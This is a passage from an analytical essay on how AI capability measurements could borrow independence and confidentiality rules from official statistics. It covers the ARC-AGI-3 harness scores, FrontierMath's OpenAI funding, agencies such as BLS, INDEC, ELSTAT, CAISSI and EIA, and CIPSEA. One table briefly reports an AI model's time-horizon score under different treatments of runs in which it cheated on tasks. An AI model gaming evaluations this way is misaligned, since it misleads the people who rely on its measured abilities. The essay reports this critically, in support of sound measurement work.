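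### GPT-6 Astra: which harness?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with the median person who finished each level, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. "Human level" is also ambiguous. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

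When the benchmark launched in March 2026, its official leaderboard did not allow custom harnesses. According to the AI news site The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who built software for the task. The concern was justified, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

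In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness handicapped its models. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary of earlier play. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but it uses these general settings in its own products and offers them to any developer. ARC Prize's objection to harnesses built for one task therefore does not really apply.

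ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six reasoning levels. Here are three of them:

| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness (the maker's own context management) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the standard harness at full effort. The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best of six reasoning levels on each harness, and they come from different levels. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

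Astra was widely reported to have scored 99.9%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published this comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher.

ARC Prize now labels the harness on every result and plans to publish both scores. That would make the same mistake harder, but it has not named either score as the headline. Under BLS-style rules, the announcement would have looked roughly like this for the two disputed results:

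| Result | Headline | Named alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 11.3 hours, cheating counted as failure (95% interval 5 to 40) | 71 hours, cheating runs dropped; more than 270 hours, cheating counted as success and outside the measurable range |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, standard harness, maximum reasoning (GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%) | 98.6%, Provider Adapter, maximum reasoning; compare only with other Provider Adapter scores |

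I have put the standard harness in the headline column because it is the same for every company. With the Provider Adapter, a higher score next year could come from a better model or from better software around it. But hardly anyone uses a model without the adapter's features, so the standard score understates what people can already do with Astra. Either score could be the headline if ARC Prize chose one before the next model arrived and tested every model both ways. BLS can compare U-6 from month to month only because it calculates U-6 every month.

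### One capability or many

A single headline number makes sense only if there is a single thing to measure. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether there is, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning level) and twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that need several tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

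Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis, then asked two questions about the economic benchmarks. The structural question was whether they form a group of their own. Zhu used factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a small number of hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. By Zhu's chosen rule, the data supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share and closely followed the models' release dates. Removing the effect of release date cut its share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed the pass mark of 15, so Zhu reported a failure. The economic benchmarks did form a group when three factors were used, but because the rule had supported only one, Zhu called the grouping exploratory and answered the structural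 question no.

Zhu tested whether one general score is enough to predict how a model will do on an economic benchmark it has not taken, hiding each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically distinguishable from zero. It held only for linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information is not specifically economic.

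I read this as modest support for a headline number with alternatives. One average captures most of the differences between models, but the separate scores add information that it misses. The study covers only one leaderboard on one day, and when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data used to predict it. It also doesn't compare the scores with any measure of real work. The link with release dates makes it harder to call the common factor "general capability", since the factor may partly reflect whatever developers have recently been training their models to do.

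### Fixing the definition too early

If METR and ARC Prize had agreed on definitions in 2024, they might have standardized the wrong ones. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the rule against custom harnesses was already causing problems four months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared. A bad official definition could do more damage than several competing ones, because people would stop considering the alternatives.

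Unemployment statisticians have had the same problem and have responded by revising their definitions. The conference adopted an earlier standard in 1954, replaced it in 1982, and in 2013 narrowed employment to work for pay or profit. Under the 2013 standard, a farmer who grows food mainly for her own family no longer counts as employed, and she counts as unemployed if she is looking for a paid job and could take one. In the United States, a magazine article in 1961 accused officials of exaggerating unemployment, and President Kennedy appointed a committee of outside experts. Its report led to a stricter rule in 1967, which required people to have made a specific effort to find work in the past four weeks. In 1994 BLS tightened its definition of discouraged workers, which roughly halved the number counted. After a revision, statistical offices also have to join the old series to the new one,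 which is a separate problem.

These revisions came decades apart, and AI moves far faster. In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by September Astra had almost reached the maximum on one harness. A conference that met every five years would be too slow to choose tasks, but it wouldn't need to. The unemployment definition does not mention any occupation or industry, which is partly why it has outlasted so many of them. Every new benchmark raises the same questions about whether cheating counts, which harness to use, which version of the model to test and how reliable it must be. Makers could agree on the answers now and let the tasks change.

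The objection is stronger for the unit of measurement. Human working time is a sensible unit for a two-hour programming task, but the METR contributor's three-year example suggests that it may mean little for long projects. If METR's horizon were already the official measure, people might keep quoting it after it stopped being meaningful. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, which show where human time stops being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. A definition could require those plots with every release and commit its makers to reviewing the unit once the plots show that it no longer works.

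## Independence from government

An agreed definition protects readers only if nobody can change it because they dislike a result. In official statistics, the people best placed to change a definition usually work in the government that pays for the statistics. A statistical body has professional independence if it can decide its methods, what it publishes and when, without approval from anyone with a stake in the result. The main EU law on statistics, Regulation 223/2009, defines independence in much the same way, and adds that statistical offices must be free from pressure by political groups, interest groups and national or EU authorities.

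The regulation treats impartiality, which covers neutral presentation and equal treatment of users, as a separate principle from independence. An office can have either without the other. A chief statistician whom no minister can overrule might still slant her releases towards a party she likes, and an office that takes orders from a minister might publish neutral figures for years because the minister never had a reason to interfere.

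Independence does not require a separate budget either. BLS is part of the Labor Department, and Congress sets its funding every year. A government can do real harm by cutting a statistical office's funding, but the usual result is fewer or worse figures rather than the figures a minister wants.

Secrecy has little to do with independence from government. Statistical offices publish as much as they can, apart from respondents' data and results awaiting release. A government laboratory that publishes nothing may be entirely under a minister's control, and outsiders could not tell.

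### The legal devices

Four main legal devices protect professional independence: a fixed term for the head of the office, dismissal only for stated causes, sole control of methods and releases, and a statute that contains these protections so that a new government can't quietly drop them.

A fixed term is supposed to separate the job of heading a statistical office from the electoral calendar. By statute, the US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term "unless sooner removed". The EU regulation leaves the length of the term to member states, but since a 2015 amendment it has required them to appoint heads of statistical offices on professional criteria only. It also forbids dismissal for reasons that compromise professional independence.

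The same amendment gives the head of each national office sole responsibility for methods, standards and procedures, and for the content and timing of releases. The head may neither seek nor take instructions from a government. In Britain, a code of practice provides these protections. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of to a minister, and required it to write the code. But the Act excluded one important matter from the code by letting ministers make the rules on who sees figures before the public does.

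In October 2024, the White House budget office issued a rule requiring government departments to let their statistical agencies decide what data to collect, how to process it and when to publish. The rule took effect that December, six weeks before the change of administration. It does not protect agency heads from being dismissed.

These texts have changed little since. The EU amended its regulation again in 2024, mainly to give statistical offices access to data that private companies hold. Britain kept its Act, though in 2025 the government split the top job at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) between a National Statistician and a separate permanent secretary. The value of these texts depends on how well they protect official statistics when a government wants a different number.

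### Argentina's price index

In January 2007 the Argentine government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistical office. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pressing her staff for the confidential names of the shops where they collected prices. One of Moreno's allies took over the index. INDEC belonged to the economy ministry, which could replace its managers at will, so the government did not need to break any of the four devices.

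For the next few years, official inflation stayed at or below about 10%, while shoppers and private economists thought actual inflation was at least twice that. The low figure also saved the government money, because payments on some of its bonds rose with the official index.

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist working in the United States, wrote software that copied prices every day from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He built a price index from each to check the official one. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) covers October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index came close to the official one. In Argentina, the online index rose more than 20% a year, while official inflation averaged about 8%.

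The other four countries make Cavallo's comparison persuasive. If supermarket websites gave a misleading picture of inflation, they should have done so elsewhere too, but they did not in Venezuela, where inflation was even higher. Cavallo could not see INDEC's internal work, so his comparison does not show who changed which number, but it makes an honest mistake very hard to believe.

In 2011 Moreno's office responded by fining several consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began to publish an average of the private figures. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data, the first time it had done this to any member.

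A new government took office in December 2015 and stopped publishing the index. For several months it referred people to the indices of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. INDEC's new index appeared in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November, almost ten years after Bevacqua's removal. The old index had also distorted the poverty rate, because the poverty line depends on prices. The last official rate under the old regime, for early 2013, was 4.7%, and the first under the new management was 32.2%.

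### Greece and Andreas Georgiou

Greece's deficit figures were already discredited when an independent statistician took over. The estimate for 2009 had risen from 3.7% of GDP in a spring forecast to 12.5% that October, just after an election, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published 13.6% the following April. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had built his career at the IMF, became head of the new statistical authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. According to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), international pressure led to his appointment. In November 2010 he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, and Eurostat accepted this figure without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data.

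Greek prosecutors then pursued Georgiou for more than a decade on two main charges. One was that he had inflated the deficit, helping to push the country deeper into austerity. An appeals council cleared him of this charge for the third time in 2019, as Xafa (2025) recounts in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*. Supreme Court prosecutors had acted to annul both earlier acquittals, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021).

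The other charge was that Georgiou had sent the revised figures for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. A court acquitted him in 2016, but prosecutors got a retrial, and the new court gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The International Statistical Institute (ISI) points out that he had done what the European Statistics Code of Practice requires. Under indicator 1.4 of the code, the head of a statistical office alone decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases, a rule meant to prevent a board from voting on figures such as the size of a deficit.

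The European Court of Human Rights found in March 2023 that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because its Supreme Court never explained why it had refused to ask the EU's court how to interpret the European Statistics Code of Practice. Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, reported that the Greek government challenged the ruling in June and dropped the challenge in July. The Supreme Court reopened the case and set a hearing for 19 September 2025, according to a letter from the American Statistical Association (2025). A year later it annulled the conviction, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026.

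Georgiou was also sued in civil court for "simple slander", which in Greek law covers true statements if they damage somebody's reputation. A court ordered him to pay €10,000 and publish large parts of the judgment as an apology, as Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution* describes. The Supreme Court annulled that ruling too, in May 2023.

The devices protected the figures. Georgiou served his five years and left in 2015, and Eurostat's number for the 2009 deficit has stayed at around 15% of GDP. The devices did much less to protect Georgiou himself. The code was a professional standard, and a Greek criminal court could give more weight to a national rule about board meetings. The EU did not write the head's sole responsibility into binding law until 2015, too late for a decision he had made in 2010. Even now, none of the four devices prevents a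 prosecution. The American Statistical Association's board warned in 2018 that the case was undermining the Greek figures then in production, according to Amstat News. The case meant that Georgiou's successors had to decide every year whether to publish numbers that might put them in court.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 BLS reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its May and June figures by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are routine, though this one was unusually large. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed that she had "faked" the numbers (CBS News, *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*) but produced no evidence.

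Trump's first choice to replace her was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of BLS. Antoni's qualifications drew sharp criticism, including from some Republicans, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September. In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him by 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). The close vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto, because they were voting on dozens of nominees at once. In the year between commissioners, William Wiatrowski, a career official and longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency.

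Two former commissioners, Kathy Utgoff, appointed by George W. Bush, and Erica Groshen, appointed by Barack Obama, told the news site Straight Arrow in spring 2026 that BLS had never rigged its figures. Groshen said that she and other experienced users had found no signs of tampering, though they were watching for them and staying in touch with staff inside the agency. Both women have reasons to defend an agency they once ran. The published figures are better evidence that the data were not altered, because they repeatedly embarrassed the White House. BLS reported job losses in several months, and on the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

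Trump dismissed Commissioner McEntarfer over a number, and no law stopped him. The statute governing her post let the president remove her before her term ended and didn't limit the grounds for doing so. The case therefore shows how weak legal protection performs against a determined president, but not how strong protection would.

Congress may not be able to give the BLS commissioner strong protection against dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the president dismiss the single director of a consumer finance agency only for stated causes. BLS also has a single head. A lawyer could argue that a commissioner who only publishes numbers has far less power than a financial regulator, but Congress could not count on the courts to agree.

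The protection that worked came from the career staff below the commissioner. The commissioner is the only political appointee at BLS and takes no part in collecting or processing the data. Career statisticians do that with methods they have fixed in advance, so replacing the commissioner does not change the next month's number. Utgoff said the staff "would revolt" at tampering, and Groshen expected mass resignations, which the public would notice. Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, told Straight Arrow that the existing protections had worked so far, but that this did not guarantee they would keep working.

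The administration's plan to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees into a new category, "Schedule Policy/Career", may be more dangerous than the dismissal, though it got less attention. The category would make these employees easier to fire, and Groshen fears that it will include statisticians. If it does, the people who would refuse to alter a figure would lose the job protection that lets them refuse. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to data or methods and that BLS will announce it beforehand with the research behind it. That is a good rule, but a later commissioner could drop it.

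The dismissal did harm even though the numbers survived. The share of American adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September, according to an American Statistical Association report. The drop was modest, and much else was in the news between the two surveys besides the dismissal. Groshen and her co-authors measured a rise in uncertainty about economic policy after the dismissal, and estimated that preserving trust in official statistics yields about $25 for every dollar of the agency's budget. One of them is a former head of the agency, which is a reason to treat the $25 estimate cautiously.

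### Britain's labour force survey

The ONS shows that an office can keep its independence and still produce bad figures. The response rate for its labour force survey, the source of Britain's unemployment figures, fell from nearly 40% before the pandemic to about 17% by the third quarter of 2023. That October, the ONS withdrew its main estimates from the survey because it no longer considered them reliable. It resumed publishing them in February 2024, labelled as still in development.

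No minister had asked for any of this, and the UK Statistics Authority was as independent as it had been in 2019. The Bank of England had to set interest rates without reliable figures for how many people were in work. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that the Labour Force Survey was missing about 930,000 workers. An independent review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, published in June 2025, put most of the blame on the management of the Office for National Statistics, which had put new projects ahead of maintaining its core surveys and had discouraged staff from reporting bad news.

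Independence may even have slowed the repair a little, since nobody outside the ONS could order it to fix the survey. But giving a minister the power to intervene in the unemployment figures would be worse. Parliament and the statistics regulator can ask questions, demand plans and remove a quality label, as they did in Britain, but that takes years.

A lack of money has similarly strained US statistics. BLS's budget has lost a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009, and its staff shrank by a fifth in the 16 months to spring 2026. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has shrunk the sample behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indices. A government can avoid an inconvenient figure by ceasing to fund it, and John Sabelhaus, a former Federal Reserve research official, worries more about such figures disappearing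 than about numbers being falsified.

### CAISSI

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while BLS had about $700 million in 2024. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, so the account of the reporting arrangement rests on the two officials.

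CAISSI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since also served as acting director. A requirement to state a cause for dismissal would have put the reason for the April firing on record. Such a requirement may be easier to create at CAISSI than at BLS, because the constitutional objection to it is strongest for agency heads appointed by the president. The Supreme Court has long given Congress more room to protect lower-ranking officials with limited duties, and the director of a small centre within a department's institute appears to be one.

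A fixed term would not have kept the second director from resigning, and it cannot fill a vacancy. BLS operated for a year without a confirmed commissioner because a career deputy stepped in. A similar rule making CAISI's most senior career scientist its acting director would have kept decisions about the centre's findings away from the institute's leadership, one of the offices the centre would need independence from.

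Sole control of releases is the protection that matters most for the missing reports, but its effect would have depended on who decided to stop publishing, which the Associated Press does not report. If somebody above CAISSI gave the order, a rule like the EU's would have made it unlawful. If the centre's own managers decided to stop, perhaps because they had too few staff, then independence protects their right to publish nothing. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports. A duty to publish, as well as the freedom to do so, would have given it a firmer basis for its questions.

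A legal duty to publish can fail too. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether new weapons work, is required by law to put its annual reports online. In 2026 it placed them behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Officials said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. The year before, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had led to cuts of about 74% in the office's staff and nearly 80% in its budget. Two members of Congress wrote a letter demanding answers. The law made the removal a clear breach and gave them grounds to complain, but it did not keep the reports online.

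CAISSI could offer a similar explanation, and sometimes it would be right. Nobody should publish a working method for testing whether a model can help to build a biological weapon. But the centre could also use a legitimate need for secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, unless the rules specify in advance what it may withhold. For example, it could always publish which model it tested, the date and the overall result, but withhold the tasks.

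The informal reporting is harder to judge. Defenders told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Statistical agencies also brief the White House, and the president's economic advisers see the jobs figures the evening before publication. But BLS has already fixed the figures by then, so the briefing cannot change them. Nobody has said publicly whether CAISSI's staff report finished results or work in progress. The EU rule against seeking or taking instructions would cover reports on work in progress, though an informal conversation leaves little evidence of an instruction.

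Impartiality was a problem even while the centre was publishing. In September 2025, its evaluation found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, and the announcement included a statement from the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance and crediting the president's AI plan. The tests may have been sound, but readers in China or in neutral countries had no reason to think the department would have published the opposite result as readily. BLS keeps ministers' comments out of its releases for this reason.

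These problems would be easier to fix if Congress wrote the centre's independence into statute. The Commerce Department set up the centre itself and, in 2025, decided on its own to change the centre's name and mission. Congress has strongly protected a small body inside a department before, when it let the Energy Information Administration publish without clearance from other officials.

A statute would matter more for CAISSI than for BLS, because CAISSI has almost none of the informal safeguards that protected the jobs figures in 2025. Groshen's group could watch for tampering because BLS has published the same figures in the same way for decades, and because banks and forecasters have other data to compare them with. CAISSI tests models that outsiders sometimes cannot use, using tasks they cannot see. Its staff is small and has already lost people, so a few resignations in protest might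 go unnoticed.

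## Independence from the companies being measured

Organizations that track AI capability depend on the companies they measure. The companies supply the models, often before public release, along with most of the data on how they build them and sometimes funding. Statistical offices rarely face this problem. The monthly payroll survey is voluntary in most US states, but if one employer declines, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still has about 121,000 others. If Anthropic refuses to let METR see its unreleased models, METR has no other source for them.

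### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It was a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, and the best models solved about 2% of them. The benchmark's main selling point was that the problems were unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. At the same time Epoch released a new version of its paper, with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch contractor on the forum LessWrong the following month. Epoch had made the mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors, in case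 they leaked. Most of them didn't know that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would test, already had the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the problem statements and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI was therefore the only company being measured that had access to the problems and solutions.

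OpenAI also controlled when Epoch could disclose the partnership. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and got it only just before o3's unveiling. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote under the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who was paying and what data the funder could see. Epoch's later statement adds that it could have told the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are consistent if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity. Epoch could then have warned its contributors in general terms, but mostly didn't. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

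There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to. Several readers told him to get the promise in writing, and one of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. A company can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on it, by scoring dozens of experimental versions on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score.

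The usual defence is a holdout set, meaning problems that the developer cannot use in this way. Besiroglu's comment described one as if it already existed. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and that he personally believed OpenAI's score but Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch's statement confirms that the set was unfinished, since Epoch was then "finalizing" 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between the two scores does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch used a different selection of problems and OpenAI had probably given its model more computing time. But for four months the only available score came from OpenAI, which owned the test.

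Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its *Funders* page now lists its paying clients. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and for two jobs in 2026, one of them an audit of the FrontierMath data, which contained errors. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for model evaluations, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024. Most of Epoch's money comes from other sources. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

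This is an improvement, with some gaps. Epoch discloses the size of most large donations but not of its company contracts, so readers can see that OpenAI is a client but not how much Epoch depends on it. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would fund its work in the situations where that work matters most. The shares are sensible insurance, but they also give Epoch a small financial stake in good news about AI.

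Disclosure lets readers discount a score, but it does not change who owns the problems. By the definition in the previous section, Epoch lacked professional independence over FrontierMath in late 2024, because a party with a stake in the result decided when Epoch could publish a fact that readers needed to interpret it. This mattered beyond mathematics, since the International AI Safety Report's October 2025 update used FrontierMath as one of its two measures of progress for policymakers.

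### The developers' own series

Epoch at least ran its own tests. For some of the most closely watched trends, the developer is the only source.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", which means directing the work while people supervise. In September 2026 it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models did the rating. An increase that large in six months would be very important, but part of it could come from the measurement. If a newer model rates the work, it may judge "leading" differently from its predecessor, and it is also rating Claude's own work. Anthropic could test for this by having an old and a new model rate the same sample of tasks, and by letting outsiders rate some of them too. Nobody outside Anthropic can run these tests without the underlying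 records.

Google's figure is simpler, but the company's description of it has changed. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he said the figure was well over 30%, but described it as the share of code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. If a programmer accepts one suggested line in a 200-line file, the whole file might count under the later wording, but only that line under the earlier one. Perhaps Google measured the same thing both times and Pichai was speaking loosely, but investors had no published definition to check him against.

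Neither company has to publish these numbers, and either could stop as soon as the numbers become awkward. There is also no reason to expect their definitions to match. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, while Google's 30% is a share of code, so a statistician could not combine them to measure how fast AI is taking over research across the industry.

### The Energy Information Administration

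American energy policy had much the same problem in the 1970s. When Arab oil producers cut off supplies in 1973, prices soared and drivers queued for petrol. Many Americans suspected the oil companies of holding back supplies to push prices up. The government could not easily show whether this was true, because it relied heavily on the industry for its information. The standard estimates of US oil and gas reserves, for instance, came from two trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association.

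Congress responded in 1974 by giving a new energy agency the power to demand information from energy companies. In 1977 it created the Department of Energy and, within it, a statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA inherited that power, and companies that refuse to answer can face civil penalties. EIA also began to estimate oil and gas reserves itself, and the trade associations soon stopped publishing their own estimates.

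Congress also gave the agency unusual freedom to publish. By law, EIA's data, analysis and forecasts are "independent of approval by any other officer ..." of the US government (EIA 2026). An energy secretary cannot hold back a report, just as an oil company cannot withhold the data that goes into it. Neither the power to publish nor the power to collect data would be much use alone. METR is now roughly in the position of a body that can publish freely but has to ask companies for data.

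EIA has begun to study AI's use of electricity. In March 2026 it launched three pilot studies of data centres, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in and around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report the electricity use, servers and cooling of at least one site. The companies could decline because EIA was running the pilots under a general clearance from the White House budget office that required answers to be voluntary, as EIA (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April.

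In the same reply EIA announced plans for a mandatory national survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. EIA meant to have it in place by 30 September 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News, but missed that date, and the survey has not begun. On 27 November EIA published a formal proposal, which Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes. Every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, enough power for roughly 250 Texas homes on a very hot day, would file once a year. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to spend nearly nine hours each on the form. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. The proposal does not include the questions or specify whether companies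 will have to answer, which is odd because EIA announced a mandatory survey in April.

The closest official precedent will take at least ten months to get from pilot to survey, even with a law from the 1970s behind it. The survey also covers electricity, and a data centre's electricity use gives little evidence of what its models can do. EIA's way of getting honest answers from companies is the more useful part of the precedent.

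### Answers that the government cannot use against the respondent

EIA plans to run the data-centre survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may use them only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying any member. It needs a company's consent to use that company's data for anything else, including regulation, law enforcement and tax collection. An employee who knowingly discloses a company's answers commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

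Outside researchers can work with some of the raw answers under the same restrictions. They must complete CIPSEA training and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may undergo a background check, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. AI companies' self-reported series lack an arrangement like this, in which people with no stake in the result can check the work without publishing anything secret.

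The bargain rests on the idea that a company will tell the truth if the truth can't hurt it. A refinery running low on stocks can report the real figure because EIA will combine it with other companies' figures and cannot pass it to a prosecutor or a competitor. Before CIPSEA, this protection was weaker. In 1991, Justice Department lawyers concluded that EIA had to give companies' confidential survey answers to the department's antitrust division on request, so respondents had good reason to be careful about what they reported. CIPSEA now prevents this for surveys conducted under its confidentiality pledge.

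A survey of data centres in Texas lacks this bargain. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for large data centres until state bodies had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes the questionnaire from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's power grid. It has more than 250 questions, on topics from water use to ownership, and more than 400 projects had to complete it. Individual answers are kept from the public and ERCOT may publish totals, much as EIA does. But ERCOT is collecting the answers for an audit that will help decide which projects get connected.

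Data-centre developers had failed to answer Texas's earlier surveys on water. A developer who wants a grid connection now has a strong reason to reply, and an equally strong reason to understate what the project will use. ERCOT therefore requires a signed statement that the answers are accurate, and it is working with the state's utility regulator to verify one group of large data centres separately. A government can get reliable answers by promising not to act on them or by checking them and punishing lies. The promise takes less effort and works even where nobody can inspect 1,400 sites, but it prevents the government from using the answers to decide anything about a particular company.

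The senators who pressed EIA for a mandatory survey seem to want both national statistics and evidence about individual companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office said the information was needed to hold data-centre companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. A survey under CIPSEA could show that data centres nationally use far more power than regulators assumed, but not that a particular company had broken its promise.

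Most people who want AI companies to disclose more intend to act on what they learn. No broad US law currently requires AI developers to reveal alarming new capabilities, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026. A Senate measure that month would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The commission investigates and sues companies, so a developer would reasonably have its lawyers write anything it reported there.

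Regulators have good reasons to want data on individual companies that they can act on. It would be absurd for a government to know that a company's models are about to become dangerous and be bound by a promise to do nothing. Users of Bureau of Labor Statistics data don't need to know whether a particular firm hired in November, and under CIPSEA a figure about one named company is not a statistic. But METR's finding of a doubled pace mattered because it concerned one named company, whose safety policy ties precautions to that pace.

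### Why a handful of companies defeats anonymity

Even if regulators named no companies and asked only for an industry total, such as the computing power that frontier developers devote to research led by AI, it would still be hard to keep each company's data confidential.

Statistical offices know that a total can give away its parts. A common safeguard is the p-percent rule. Call the total *T*, the largest company's figure *x*₁ and the second largest's *x*₂. The office publishes the total only if

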